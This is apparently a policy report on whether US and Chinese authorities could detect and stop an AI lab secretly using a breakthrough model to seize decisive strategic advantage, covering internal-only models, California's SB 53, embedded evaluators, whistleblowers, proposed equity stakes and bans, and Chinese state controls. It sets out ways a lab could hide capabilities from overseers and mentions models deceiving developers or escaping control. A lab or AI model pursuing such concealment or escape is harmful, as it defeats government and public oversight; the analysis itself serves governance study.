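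This is the closest real case to a lab with a strategic capability that nobody outside knows about. Being able to read a rival's encrypted messages would give a large military advantage, though not a decisive one by itself. The companies went to the government when the capability was only plausible, and the government responded with a request rather than an order or a seizure. The early contact counts against the belief that officials would learn of a breakthrough only when it was too late.

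But the companies had good reasons to disclose the weaknesses. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and no company can get the whole internet to replace it. They also had no apparent plan to use the weaknesses themselves. A lab that meant to use its lead before anyone could interfere would have had reason to keep quiet, and nothing in VandeHei's account suggests that the NSA would have found out without being told.

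Several companies and at least two agencies kept a major discovery out of the news from the summer until December. This shows that these companies can keep a technical secret for about as long as a lab-led exit might take, though employees may have felt less need to go to a reporter because the government already knew.

### Models that stay inside the company

A lab can use a model for AI research, including building its successor, as soon as the model is good enough, often weeks or months before it is ready for customers. A review tied to release therefore shows officials what the lab could do some time ago, and this delay matters more as research speeds up. Officials also can't tell from testing one model whether the lab has a stronger one. A lab could hide a breakthrough by continuing to submit ordinary models on schedule, and still look fully cooperative.

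The leading companies already have stronger models than the ones they sell, and according to Mills's November report, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a policy could be a sincere safety measure, but the next models would then never reach the point at which the June order calls for a review.

Anthropic's pause in November shows how this could happen without any intent to deceive. The training delay Amodei announced on 30 November applies to pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, and lasts until January at the earliest. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. While the pause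 on releases lasts, Anthropic can keep using and improving models it has no plan to release, and the framework gives officials fewer occasions to ask about them. Officials can still call the company, but its June promise of early access applies only before a broad release.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research would give officials time to examine the model before it began to speed up the lab's work. A review at that point would be much more useful than one before release, but Anthropic can drop the wait at any time.

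### What California requires

The clearest legal duty to report on internal models comes from a state law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that how California implements it will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

Under the Act, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially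 higher risk of catastrophe.

A company that obeyed the law in good faith would give California some idea of what it was doing internally, but one that wanted to conceal a breakthrough could do so fairly easily. It writes the summaries itself, and they cover risk rather than capability, so it could truthfully report that its strongest model was under control. It might also finish its plan in the three months between summaries. If it lied, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size.

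The summaries also go to the state rather than the federal government, and an emergency office in Sacramento is not well placed to recognize a shift in the balance of power. The state may pass incident reports to Washington. Congress has considered a federal equivalent, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act. According to Tech Policy Press, it would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, but that notification would also depend on an incident having occurred.

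### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators who work inside the lab would be much harder to fool. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

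People with this kind of access would probably notice if staff around them were using a model far more capable than any the company had disclosed. They could also check things that outsiders cannot, such as whether Anthropic is keeping to its own pause. At a lab that has admitted them, they are the best existing obstacle to keeping a breakthrough secret.

The AI evaluators have less authority than bank examiners. A bank cannot send its examiners home, because they work for the regulator and are there by law. The AI evaluators work for nonprofits and private firms under contract with the lab, which could end the arrangement or move a sensitive project to a team they never meet. Ending it would be a warning sign, so a careful company would more likely narrow the scope or ask for a delay. A lab six months ahead could carry out a good part of its plan during a delay of a few weeks. The published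 terms also concern reports to the public, which are a slow way to alert a government.

### Whistleblowers and leaks

Employees know the most about unreleased models, and a company cannot run a large project without some of them. The leaks to Mills suggest that a lab with worried staff could not keep its general situation secret for long. California's law protects employees whose job is to handle the risk of safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities. Engineers in other roles may not be protected, even though they might be the first to see a breakthrough.

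Leaks tend to convey alarm more than detail. Mills's sources told the public that the models were powerful and hard to control, but not how powerful they were or what a lab could do to its rivals with them. An official reading the story would have to ask the company, so the government would again be relying on the company's answer. Employees who believe that their lab is the only careful one may also agree with a lab-led exit and might keep quiet about it, and a company could choose its inner circle for that belief.

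As AI takes over more of a lab's work, fewer people will need to know about its unreleased models, as Kastner's scenario illustrates. A secret is much easier to keep among 20 people than among 500.

### Suppliers and the power to ask

Cloud providers and chip suppliers also have some information about a lab's work. A provider knows how much computing power a lab is using and roughly when, but not what the work produces. Amazon showed in the dispute over Fable 5 that a supplier may go to the government. A huge increase in computing power for internal research would be suspicious, but the labs are expanding so quickly that officials might take it for ordinary growth. If the breakthrough were a better method that needed less computing power, suppliers might see nothing unusual.

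The government could use the Defense Production Act to require each lab to report the test results of its strongest internal model every month. A false answer would put executives at risk of prosecution, a much stronger deterrent than California's fine. The published parts of the June order do not use this power. The public does not know whether the secret framework or the NSA's private dealings with the labs go further, and a company planning to act alone would not know either unless officials had already asked it for its results.

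## Proposals in the United States: part-ownership, a ban or light regulation

Whether officials use their legal powers, or even ask the right questions, depends on what they want from the labs. In 2026, people in or near power proposed buying stakes in AI companies, taking them over, banning superintelligence, or leaving the industry mostly alone.

### Shares in AI companies

The idea of a public stake came from the industry. Sam Altman pitched it to President Trump in early 2025, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "public wealth fund". On 5 June Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and that people would then like AI better. He said he had spoken to all the companies, which surprised some of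 them, according to four people cited in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

Four days earlier, on 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a much more demanding bill. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to firms with gross receipts above $200 million, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, so it would probably reach well beyond the leading labs. Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

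A stake that only pays dividends would not let the government stop a training run, so voting rights matter more than the size of the payout.

| Who proposed it | Where the shares would go | Votes or income |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A public fund or similar vehicle, starting with 5% of OpenAI | Income for the public; no voting terms announced |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | "Trump Accounts", which are investment accounts for children | Income |
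| Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | A type of sovereign wealth fund | Not settled |
| Bernie Sanders | A fund run by a seven-member public commission | Both, with half of the shares |

The administration has taken both kinds of stake before. In August 2025 it converted subsidies into a 9.9% stake in Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. At US Steel it holds a single "golden share", which lets the president veto plant closures and some other decisions but gives the government no share of the profits. A golden share with a veto over large training runs would give the government much more control over a lab than a right to 5% of its dividends.

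Sanders's commission would use its votes to block decisions that it thought would hurt the public. But shareholders rarely vote on what a lab trains or how it uses a model internally, because managers make those decisions and directors supervise them. Board seats would give the government more influence over those decisions. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government equal representation on each board. Public directors could ask about unreleased models and deadlock a vote to go ahead, provided that managers brought the matter to the board.

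None of this had produced a public stake in a leading lab by early December. On 10 June Trump promised to meet "12 or 15 executives" soon. A week later the meeting had not happened, and *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Bessent and Lutnick favored different structures for the stakes, that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic, and that Republican senator Cynthia Lummis called the idea a "head-scratcher". The June export order against Anthropic made the talks more awkward.

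In early July OpenAI was reportedly offering a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion, and hoping other labs would do the same. Tom's Hardware points out that this news came six days after the government held back GPT-5.6. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), thinks Trump was really demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests the labs may want insurance against regulation, among other things.

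Owning a stake in an AI lab could make the government less willing to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that officials deciding whether to limit an OpenAI release would have a financial interest in the decision. Players in the European wargames had the same problem and hesitated to act against a developer their government had funded.

### Full nationalization and the case against it

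The advocates of full nationalization mostly write from outside government. Ackerman fears AI as a weapon, while the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object mainly to the profit motive. In an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, they recall that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies like Google would do with AI, and argue that market incentives then turned both labs into that kind of company. They think public ownership could align the models with democratic values. Their argument concerns who should run AI in ordinary times, so it is little help in predicting how fast a government would seize a lab in an emergency.

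Some company leaders take the prospect of nationalization seriously. Around the start of March, as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic, Altman said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Altman did not think nationalization very likely on the current course. The chief executive of Palantir, a large defense software company, warned that an industry that threatened white-collar jobs and refused to help the military should expect to be nationalized.

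Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright government ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing. (Cheng and Katzke, who predicted a gradual increase in state control, used "soft" to mean power over decisions instead.) Thierer argues that competition reveals which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI companies would have to pick the winners themselves. He prefers broad taxes or general regulation. His argument is reasonable for a market with several strong labs, but it is much weaker against intervention in a lab that is about to put all its competitors out of action, because competition would end either way.

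David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, worries more about what the state would do with the technology. Ma quotes his warning that a "central government AI" could rewrite history, put Americans under mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Sacks thought companies and government were already merging, and that public ownership would speed this up. His warning supports the coup argument of Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, but it gives a president who wanted such a system no reason not to build it.

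Bostrom (2025) offers an alternative to nationalization in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more private companies would build AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, including rival ones. A company could separate voting rights from profits. In Bostrom's illustration, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 or 1,000 votes would go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, or to founders and other key parties.

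The host government would still regulate the company. It could block unsafe products, vet technical staff and stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares. To make these promises harder to break, the company could put data centers in several countries. Those countries could seize the data centers as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

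Bostrom argues that property law is older and sturdier than any institution invented for AGI, and that powerful people who own shares will want to defend it. Rival states could buy a share of the benefits and some influence, which might make them less hostile and less eager to race. He also disputes that a government project would be fairer, since one owned by the United States would exclude about 96% of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 is complete equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he estimates that such a project would score 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership.

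The plan is fairly close to how the industry already works, which makes it more practical than a new world body. But the government's promises would be least credible when a lab was nearing decisive strategic advantage. A president who believed that a company could soon overthrow the government would have little reason to respect its shareholders, and the company could hardly count on courts to make him. American politics in 2026 also moved against the plan. Sanders proposed the kind of special tax that Bostrom wants governments to rule out, and the June export order cut off every foreigner. Even if the United States kept all its promises, it could still halt the lab's work, so the plan would protect the owners' property without giving managers the freedom to carry out a lab-led exit.

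### The proposed ban on superintelligence

On 3 September, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 23 September, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covers AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This last criterion is close to a definition of decisive strategic advantage, which none of the other proposals addresses so directly.

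The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

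Unlike the June executive order, the bill would apply to models that a company never releases. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which a lab would need to turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. This is a strong objection to the drafting, because if courts read the bill that way, the government would have to shut down every frontier lab at once, including those nowhere near a decisive advantage.

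ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. A few employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a deal with China to end the race, would not endorse it. In November Casar turned to a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans in the next Congress. METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A narrow ban would be easier to pass, but Trump could veto it, and officials would still need inspectors or informants inside the labs to enforce it.

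### Trump's statements from September to November

On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China.

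He appeared to reject regulation again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, but news agencies disagree about one word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". "Robust" would seem to rule out a strong domestic law, while "globalist" could be aimed only at international control and better fits his remarks at the United Nations. In both versions he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology, but said that its "bad elements" needed very careful management.

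He announced no new rule in the speech, so officials could continue as before. Only days earlier, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the United States had moved to limit several countries' ability to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The administration opposes regulation but evidently makes exceptions for national security.

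### Stated positions and conduct in a crisis

The administration's general statements were a poor guide to what it did in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order rejecting licensing, and on 5 June he talked about a partnership with the AI companies. But on 12 June his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to stop selling its newest models until officials approved them.

One reason is that different officials took the lead at different times. Mueller reports that Bessent had a large influence on the June order, and that officials then told Lutnick's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop its similar work while they implemented the order. Trump soon put Lutnick in charge of the export controls on Anthropic, and the center's director joined the talks with the company. A lab trying to predict the government's response would need to know which official was handling its case at the time.

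Some of Trump's preferences have been more consistent. He wants to beat China, he likes deals in which companies give something up, and his administration has refused to let a supplier limit what the military does. If an American lab were close to a decisive advantage, he would therefore probably try to secure that advantage for the United States, starting with an offer to the company's leaders. A lab that wanted to slow down, or to use its lead without him, would be asking him to give up what he has said decides the race, so he would have a strong motive to use force against it if the offer failed.

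Congress is much less likely than the president to decide how the government responds, because Sanders's bills would take months to pass and longer to put into effect. If no lab comes close to a decisive advantage before Trump's term ends in January 2029, the next president's views will matter more. Possible candidates are already publishing plans, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California has signed an order to speed up independent oversight of AI companies.

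## How China's party-state controls private AI firms

Chinese officials can stop almost any company once they decide to, but it is less certain that they would notice a breakthrough in time or could take over a lab without ruining it. Chinese labs have little of the protection that American labs get from the courts, which can block an order, and from Congress, which must vote to give a president new powers over them. For this reason, people often assume that no Chinese company could carry out a plan of its own. The Cairo Review calls a similar assumption in Washington, that Beijing could nationalize its leading labs overnight, "partly true and mostly misleading".

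### The means of control

The Communist Party's constitution requires a Party branch in any workplace with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. By the Party's count, 73% of private companies had one in 2017. In a state-owned company, the Party committee considers major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the branch's formal job is only to see that the firm follows the law and Party policy, and to lead the trade union. It has no legal power to stop a training run, but its members know what goes on inside the company and answer to a higher Party committee outside it. However, the branch secretary is often a senior manager, who may care more about the company's success than about warning officials.

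The state also buys small stakes, usually about 1%, in internet companies, and these carry special rights. In April 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. The stake came with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Officials designed these stakes to control news and video. A state-appointed director could ask about AI research, but managers can start a training run without a board vote. The public directors that Bernie Sanders proposed for American labs would face the same limit.

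The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". Anyone who obstructs that work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Intelligence officers can also requisition sites and buildings, but must return them and pay compensation. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist goes, but officers who knew that a lab's weights were worth requesting could probably use it to obtain a copy. American officials would struggle to do the same under the Defense Production Act.

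Registration gives Chinese officials only limited information about what a lab's models can do. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Under a 2024 standard, developers should test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern the content of its answers, such as political statements or discrimination. The rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A lab that kept its best model to itself would therefore not have to register it. It would also avoid a review under the American order of June 2026, because that review is triggered by a release.

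Officials have more influence over unreleased models through chips, data centers and money. The state owns the largest banks, companies must file with the securities regulator before listing abroad, and big data centers need official approval for their energy use. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told the biggest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. The Cairo Review adds that central state-owned companies are expanding their computing power, and that China's current five-year plan provides for leasing out computing power and for monitoring and directing its use nationally. If most private labs came to rent their computing power from the state, officials could slow a project without giving its managers an order, though a lab with its own cluster would be harder to slow this way.

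The newest controls restrict who can leave the country. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval before traveling abroad (cited in a Taiwanese news report, 吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控*). China already had such limits for nuclear scientists, key university researchers and managers of state-owned companies. General exit rules followed on 15 September. The state-run *China Daily* describes exit bans for people suspected of breaking export or technology-trade rules in a way that could put Chinese industry or technology at risk (cited in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules*, 2026). Suspicion alone therefore appears to be enough for a ban.

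Later that month, officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's *Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям зі штучного інтелекту* (2026), citing Bloomberg, the government plans to add more people to the list. These limits make it very hard to move a secret project abroad, but they wouldn't stop a team from finishing one in Hangzhou or Beijing. They may also help a lab by keeping its researchers from joining American competitors.

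### Ant Group and Didi

The best-known case of the Chinese state stopping a private company is the halted stock market listing of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. Ant planned to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest listing in history, and trading was due to start on 5 November 2020. In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October, its founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and criticized financial regulators. On 2 November four agencies summoned Ma and two Ant executives and published draft rules that would limit Ant's lending business. The Shanghai exchange halted the listing the next day, citing the changed regulatory environment, although the rules were not yet in force.

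Officials stopped Ant's IPO within ten days, then took almost three years to finish restructuring the company, without the state ever taking ownership of it. In April 2021 they ordered Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from over 50% to about 6%, and that July regulators fined the company 7.1 billion yuan (about $1 billion).

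Ant had disclosed its plans in a public prospectus, and the securities regulator had cleared the listing about two weeks before the exchange stopped it. The case therefore shows how fast Chinese officials can reverse a decision when senior leaders care, but it offers little evidence of how soon they would discover something a company was hiding.

The ride-hailing company Didi is a more useful precedent for a lab that wants to act first. In 2021 the internet regulator reportedly suggested that Didi postpone its New York listing and check its data security. Didi went ahead on 30 June. Regulators opened a review on 2 July and ordered app stores to remove its main app two days later. Didi left the New York exchange within a year and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan. Regulators could still punish Didi after it listed because the listing gave it no power over the state. They might not have been able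 to punish a company that had used the same few days to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### DeepSeek before and after January 2025

DeepSeek is the strongest evidence that a Chinese lab can make major progress before the central government takes much interest. Liang Wenfeng, who ran the Hangzhou hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for it with the fund's money. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls began, so DeepSeek didn't need a state bank, a state data center or a foreign investor. In early 2024 regulators were pressuring High-Flyer's industry, but over computer-driven trading, not AI. When DeepSeek became famous, it had no known state shareholder.

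Officials quickly took an interest in DeepSeek once it had succeeded. On 20 January 2025, the day the company released its R1 model, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. Four weeks later, he and Jack Ma attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs. By mid-March, reporters wrote that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports and that provincial officials were screening investors before they could meet the company. Liang stayed in charge, and DeepSeek continued to publish its models' weights.

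Officials also encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the attempt had failed, that DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training, and that the model was late as a result. The Cairo Review calls the general problem a paradox of control, because Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but a lab under orders may lose its best researchers and fall behind.

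DeepSeek published papers and released several models before R1, and the invitation to meet the premier suggests that some officials were following it before foreign investors panicked. But a lab of fewer than 200 people had come close to the frontier with its own money and chips. Officials would have had much less reason to look at it if it had kept R1 secret.

### Two interventions in 2026

Chinese authorities forced Meta to give up Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, even though Manus had moved to Singapore before the sale. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved after an American investment firm led a $75 million funding round in May 2025. Meta bought it in late December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities started an investigation soon afterward,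 and the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law" but obeyed China's order to unwind it. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by 12 June. Manus announced on 11 August that it would be independent again. Its founders took back control, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its future ownership as unsettled, with the technology company Tencent as a possible largest shareholder.

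Beijing's order worked even though Manus was based in Singapore and owned by Meta, an American company, so a lab probably couldn't escape Beijing's control by moving its headquarters. But cutting the ties took nearly half a year from the sale, which gave Meta months to learn how Manus's product worked. The delay did little harm because Manus was far from a decisive advantage.

The other intervention followed a report published on 10 September by the American company Anthropic, alleging that DeepSeek and another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, had passed their users' questions to Claude without telling them. By 22 September the internet regulator was investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that the regulator sent staff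 to both companies' offices and questioned executives. The regulator feared that military, police and business data might have reached the United States.

If the allegation was true, two of China's most closely watched labs were sending sensitive data to a foreign competitor, and the regulator seems to have acted only after that competitor published the details. The regulator may have known earlier and done nothing, but even if it hadn't known, it had failed to prevent the practice at companies whose staff already needed permission to go abroad. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the investigation did not focus on Alibaba, whose alleged use of Claude's answers to train its own models was larger.

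| Company | What set off the intervention | First known action | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Ma's speech, 24 October 2020 | Ma summoned and draft rules published, 2 November | 9 days | Listing halted the next day, then restructuring, a fine and Ma's loss of control |
| Didi | New York listing, 30 June 2021 | Security review, 2 July | 2 days | App removed, a fine and departure from New York |
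| DeepSeek | Release of R1, 20 January 2025 | Reports of travel limits, mid-March | Under 2 months | Founder still in charge |
| Manus | Sale to Meta, late December 2025 | Investigation | Soon afterward | Ties with Meta cut by mid-June 2026 |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | Anthropic's report, 10 September 2026 | Investigation known by 22 September | 12 days at most | No published result |

All five interventions followed a public event, so they don't show how quickly officials would react to something a company had kept secret.

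### Where control could fail

The Chinese state consists of many offices with different priorities. The securities regulator approved Ant's listing while other financial agencies were preparing to restrain the company. In AI, the internet regulator is concerned with content and data, the planning agency with investment and growth, and city governments with having a successful local lab. A mayor whose city has a successful AI company may choose to praise it rather than report it to Beijing.

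Local officials can also misjudge a technology badly. From 2017 the city of Wuhan backed a chipmaker called HSMC, which planned to invest 128 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion). The company ran out of money before making any chips, and the local government took it over in late 2020. Other officials with no more expertise could make the opposite mistake and underestimate a strong company. They also have many companies to watch. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models.

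Even if officials ignored it, a small lab would have to overtake the American leaders, who were some months ahead of the best Chinese models in late 2026. It would probably also have to rent or buy far more computing power than High-Flyer once owned, which suppliers, banks and local power companies would notice. A breakthrough that needed little computing power would be the easiest to hide and the most dangerous to the Party's control.

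Open weights also limit state power. By September 2026, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all published the full weights of leading models, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), an article for a Chinese reading society. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws, though a single test is weak evidence of hacking ability in practice. The US government had forced Mythos 5 offline in June, while the Chinese government let Zhipu release GLM-5.3 to anyone. If Chinese officials later decided that GLM-5.3 was dangerous, they could delete it from Chinese websites but could not recall the copies abroad.

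A Chinese company that planned to act alone would have to stop publishing its best models. If DeepSeek or Moonshot did this, people in China and abroad would notice, although the company could plausibly say it needed the income or officials had asked it to stop.

### Seize, merge or steer

The Chinese state has taken over large private companies before. In June 2017 police detained Wu Xiaohui, the chairman of the insurer Anbang, which had spent heavily on foreign hotels and was financially fragile. The insurance regulator took control of the company in February 2018, a court sentenced Wu to 18 years in prison that May, and a new state-owned insurer later received much of the business. Officials could do the same to an AI lab, but they would gain less, because an insurer's assets keep most of their value under new managers, while a lab depends on a few hundred researchers who know how to build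 the next model.

The Cairo Review therefore expects "state steering" and thinks formal nationalization would come only if this failed. It lists five conditions that might lead Beijing to consider harder measures:

- one lab becomes indispensable but resists guidance;
- an AI model causes a major safety or political incident;
- there is a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan;
- an American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose aims differ from the state's;
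- labs escape control over their computing power, for example by using clusters abroad.

A lab close to decisive advantage that refused to cooperate would, almost by definition, meet the first condition. Even then, The Cairo Review predicts that officials would begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access, control over the lab's computing power and direct instructions. That seems right if they have time, but they would have little reason to start with these milder measures if they believed the lab's managers could overpower the Party within weeks. The detention of Anbang's chairman shows that officials can remove a company's leader months before they change its ownership.

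A merger makes the most sense if China is behind. American export controls have made advanced chips scarce, and one project could pool the chips that several labs use to train similar models. This is also why China merges its labs in *AI 2027*. But Chinese labs already learn a great deal from one another's published weights and papers, and a merger would end the competition that produced DeepSeek. The fourth condition on the list could change this, because officials who thought an American lab was about to win might accept the loss of competition.

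If a lab cooperates, the most likely arrangement is similar to what happened at DeepSeek. The founder would stay, officials would move into the building, and Beijing would make the decisions about training and release. This would end any private plan as surely as seizing the lab would, without the risk that the researchers stop working.

### The planning agency and *Qiushi* in November 2026

China still has no single national law on AI, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business outlet Caixin (财新网). On 3 November the planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, having made a similar promise on 31 July. The cabinet included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025, so another delay would not be surprising.

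Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, also described safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI, and said the government would push developers to disclose risks promptly and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. His remarks appear at length in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026), a report for a Chinese business newspaper. The standards could close the gap in the 2023 rules if they applied to training and internal use. A duty to report incidents would not close it, and neither would the American task force's planned reporting system. Wang also promised test zones with lighter supervision and lower compliance costs, so the agency evidently doesn't want the law to slow companies down much.

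The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further on 16 November in an essay titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and could even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The November warning covers frontier models in general, whereas a July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), discussed an escape by OpenAI's test models and mainly blamed American policy.

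The essay may not signal a change of policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, that it doesn't call for slower development, and that some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely. Most of the essay is about international rules, and it suggests that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. It doesn't discuss a Chinese company gaining too much power. But officials who take the warning seriously would have a reason to look inside labs that try to automate AI research, and some of those labs are easy to identify. Zhipu, for example, has said publicly that it wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

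### Compared with the United States

Chinese officials summoned Jack Ma nine days after his speech, and the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, so China isn't clearly faster at taking the first step. But Chinese companies have less legal recourse afterward. In the US, Anthropic won a temporary court order 17 days after it sued the government. Chinese law also lets companies sue agencies, but the Party leads the courts, and neither Ant nor Didi is known to have sued. A Chinese lab therefore couldn't expect a judge to block the government's action in time to preserve even part of a short lead.

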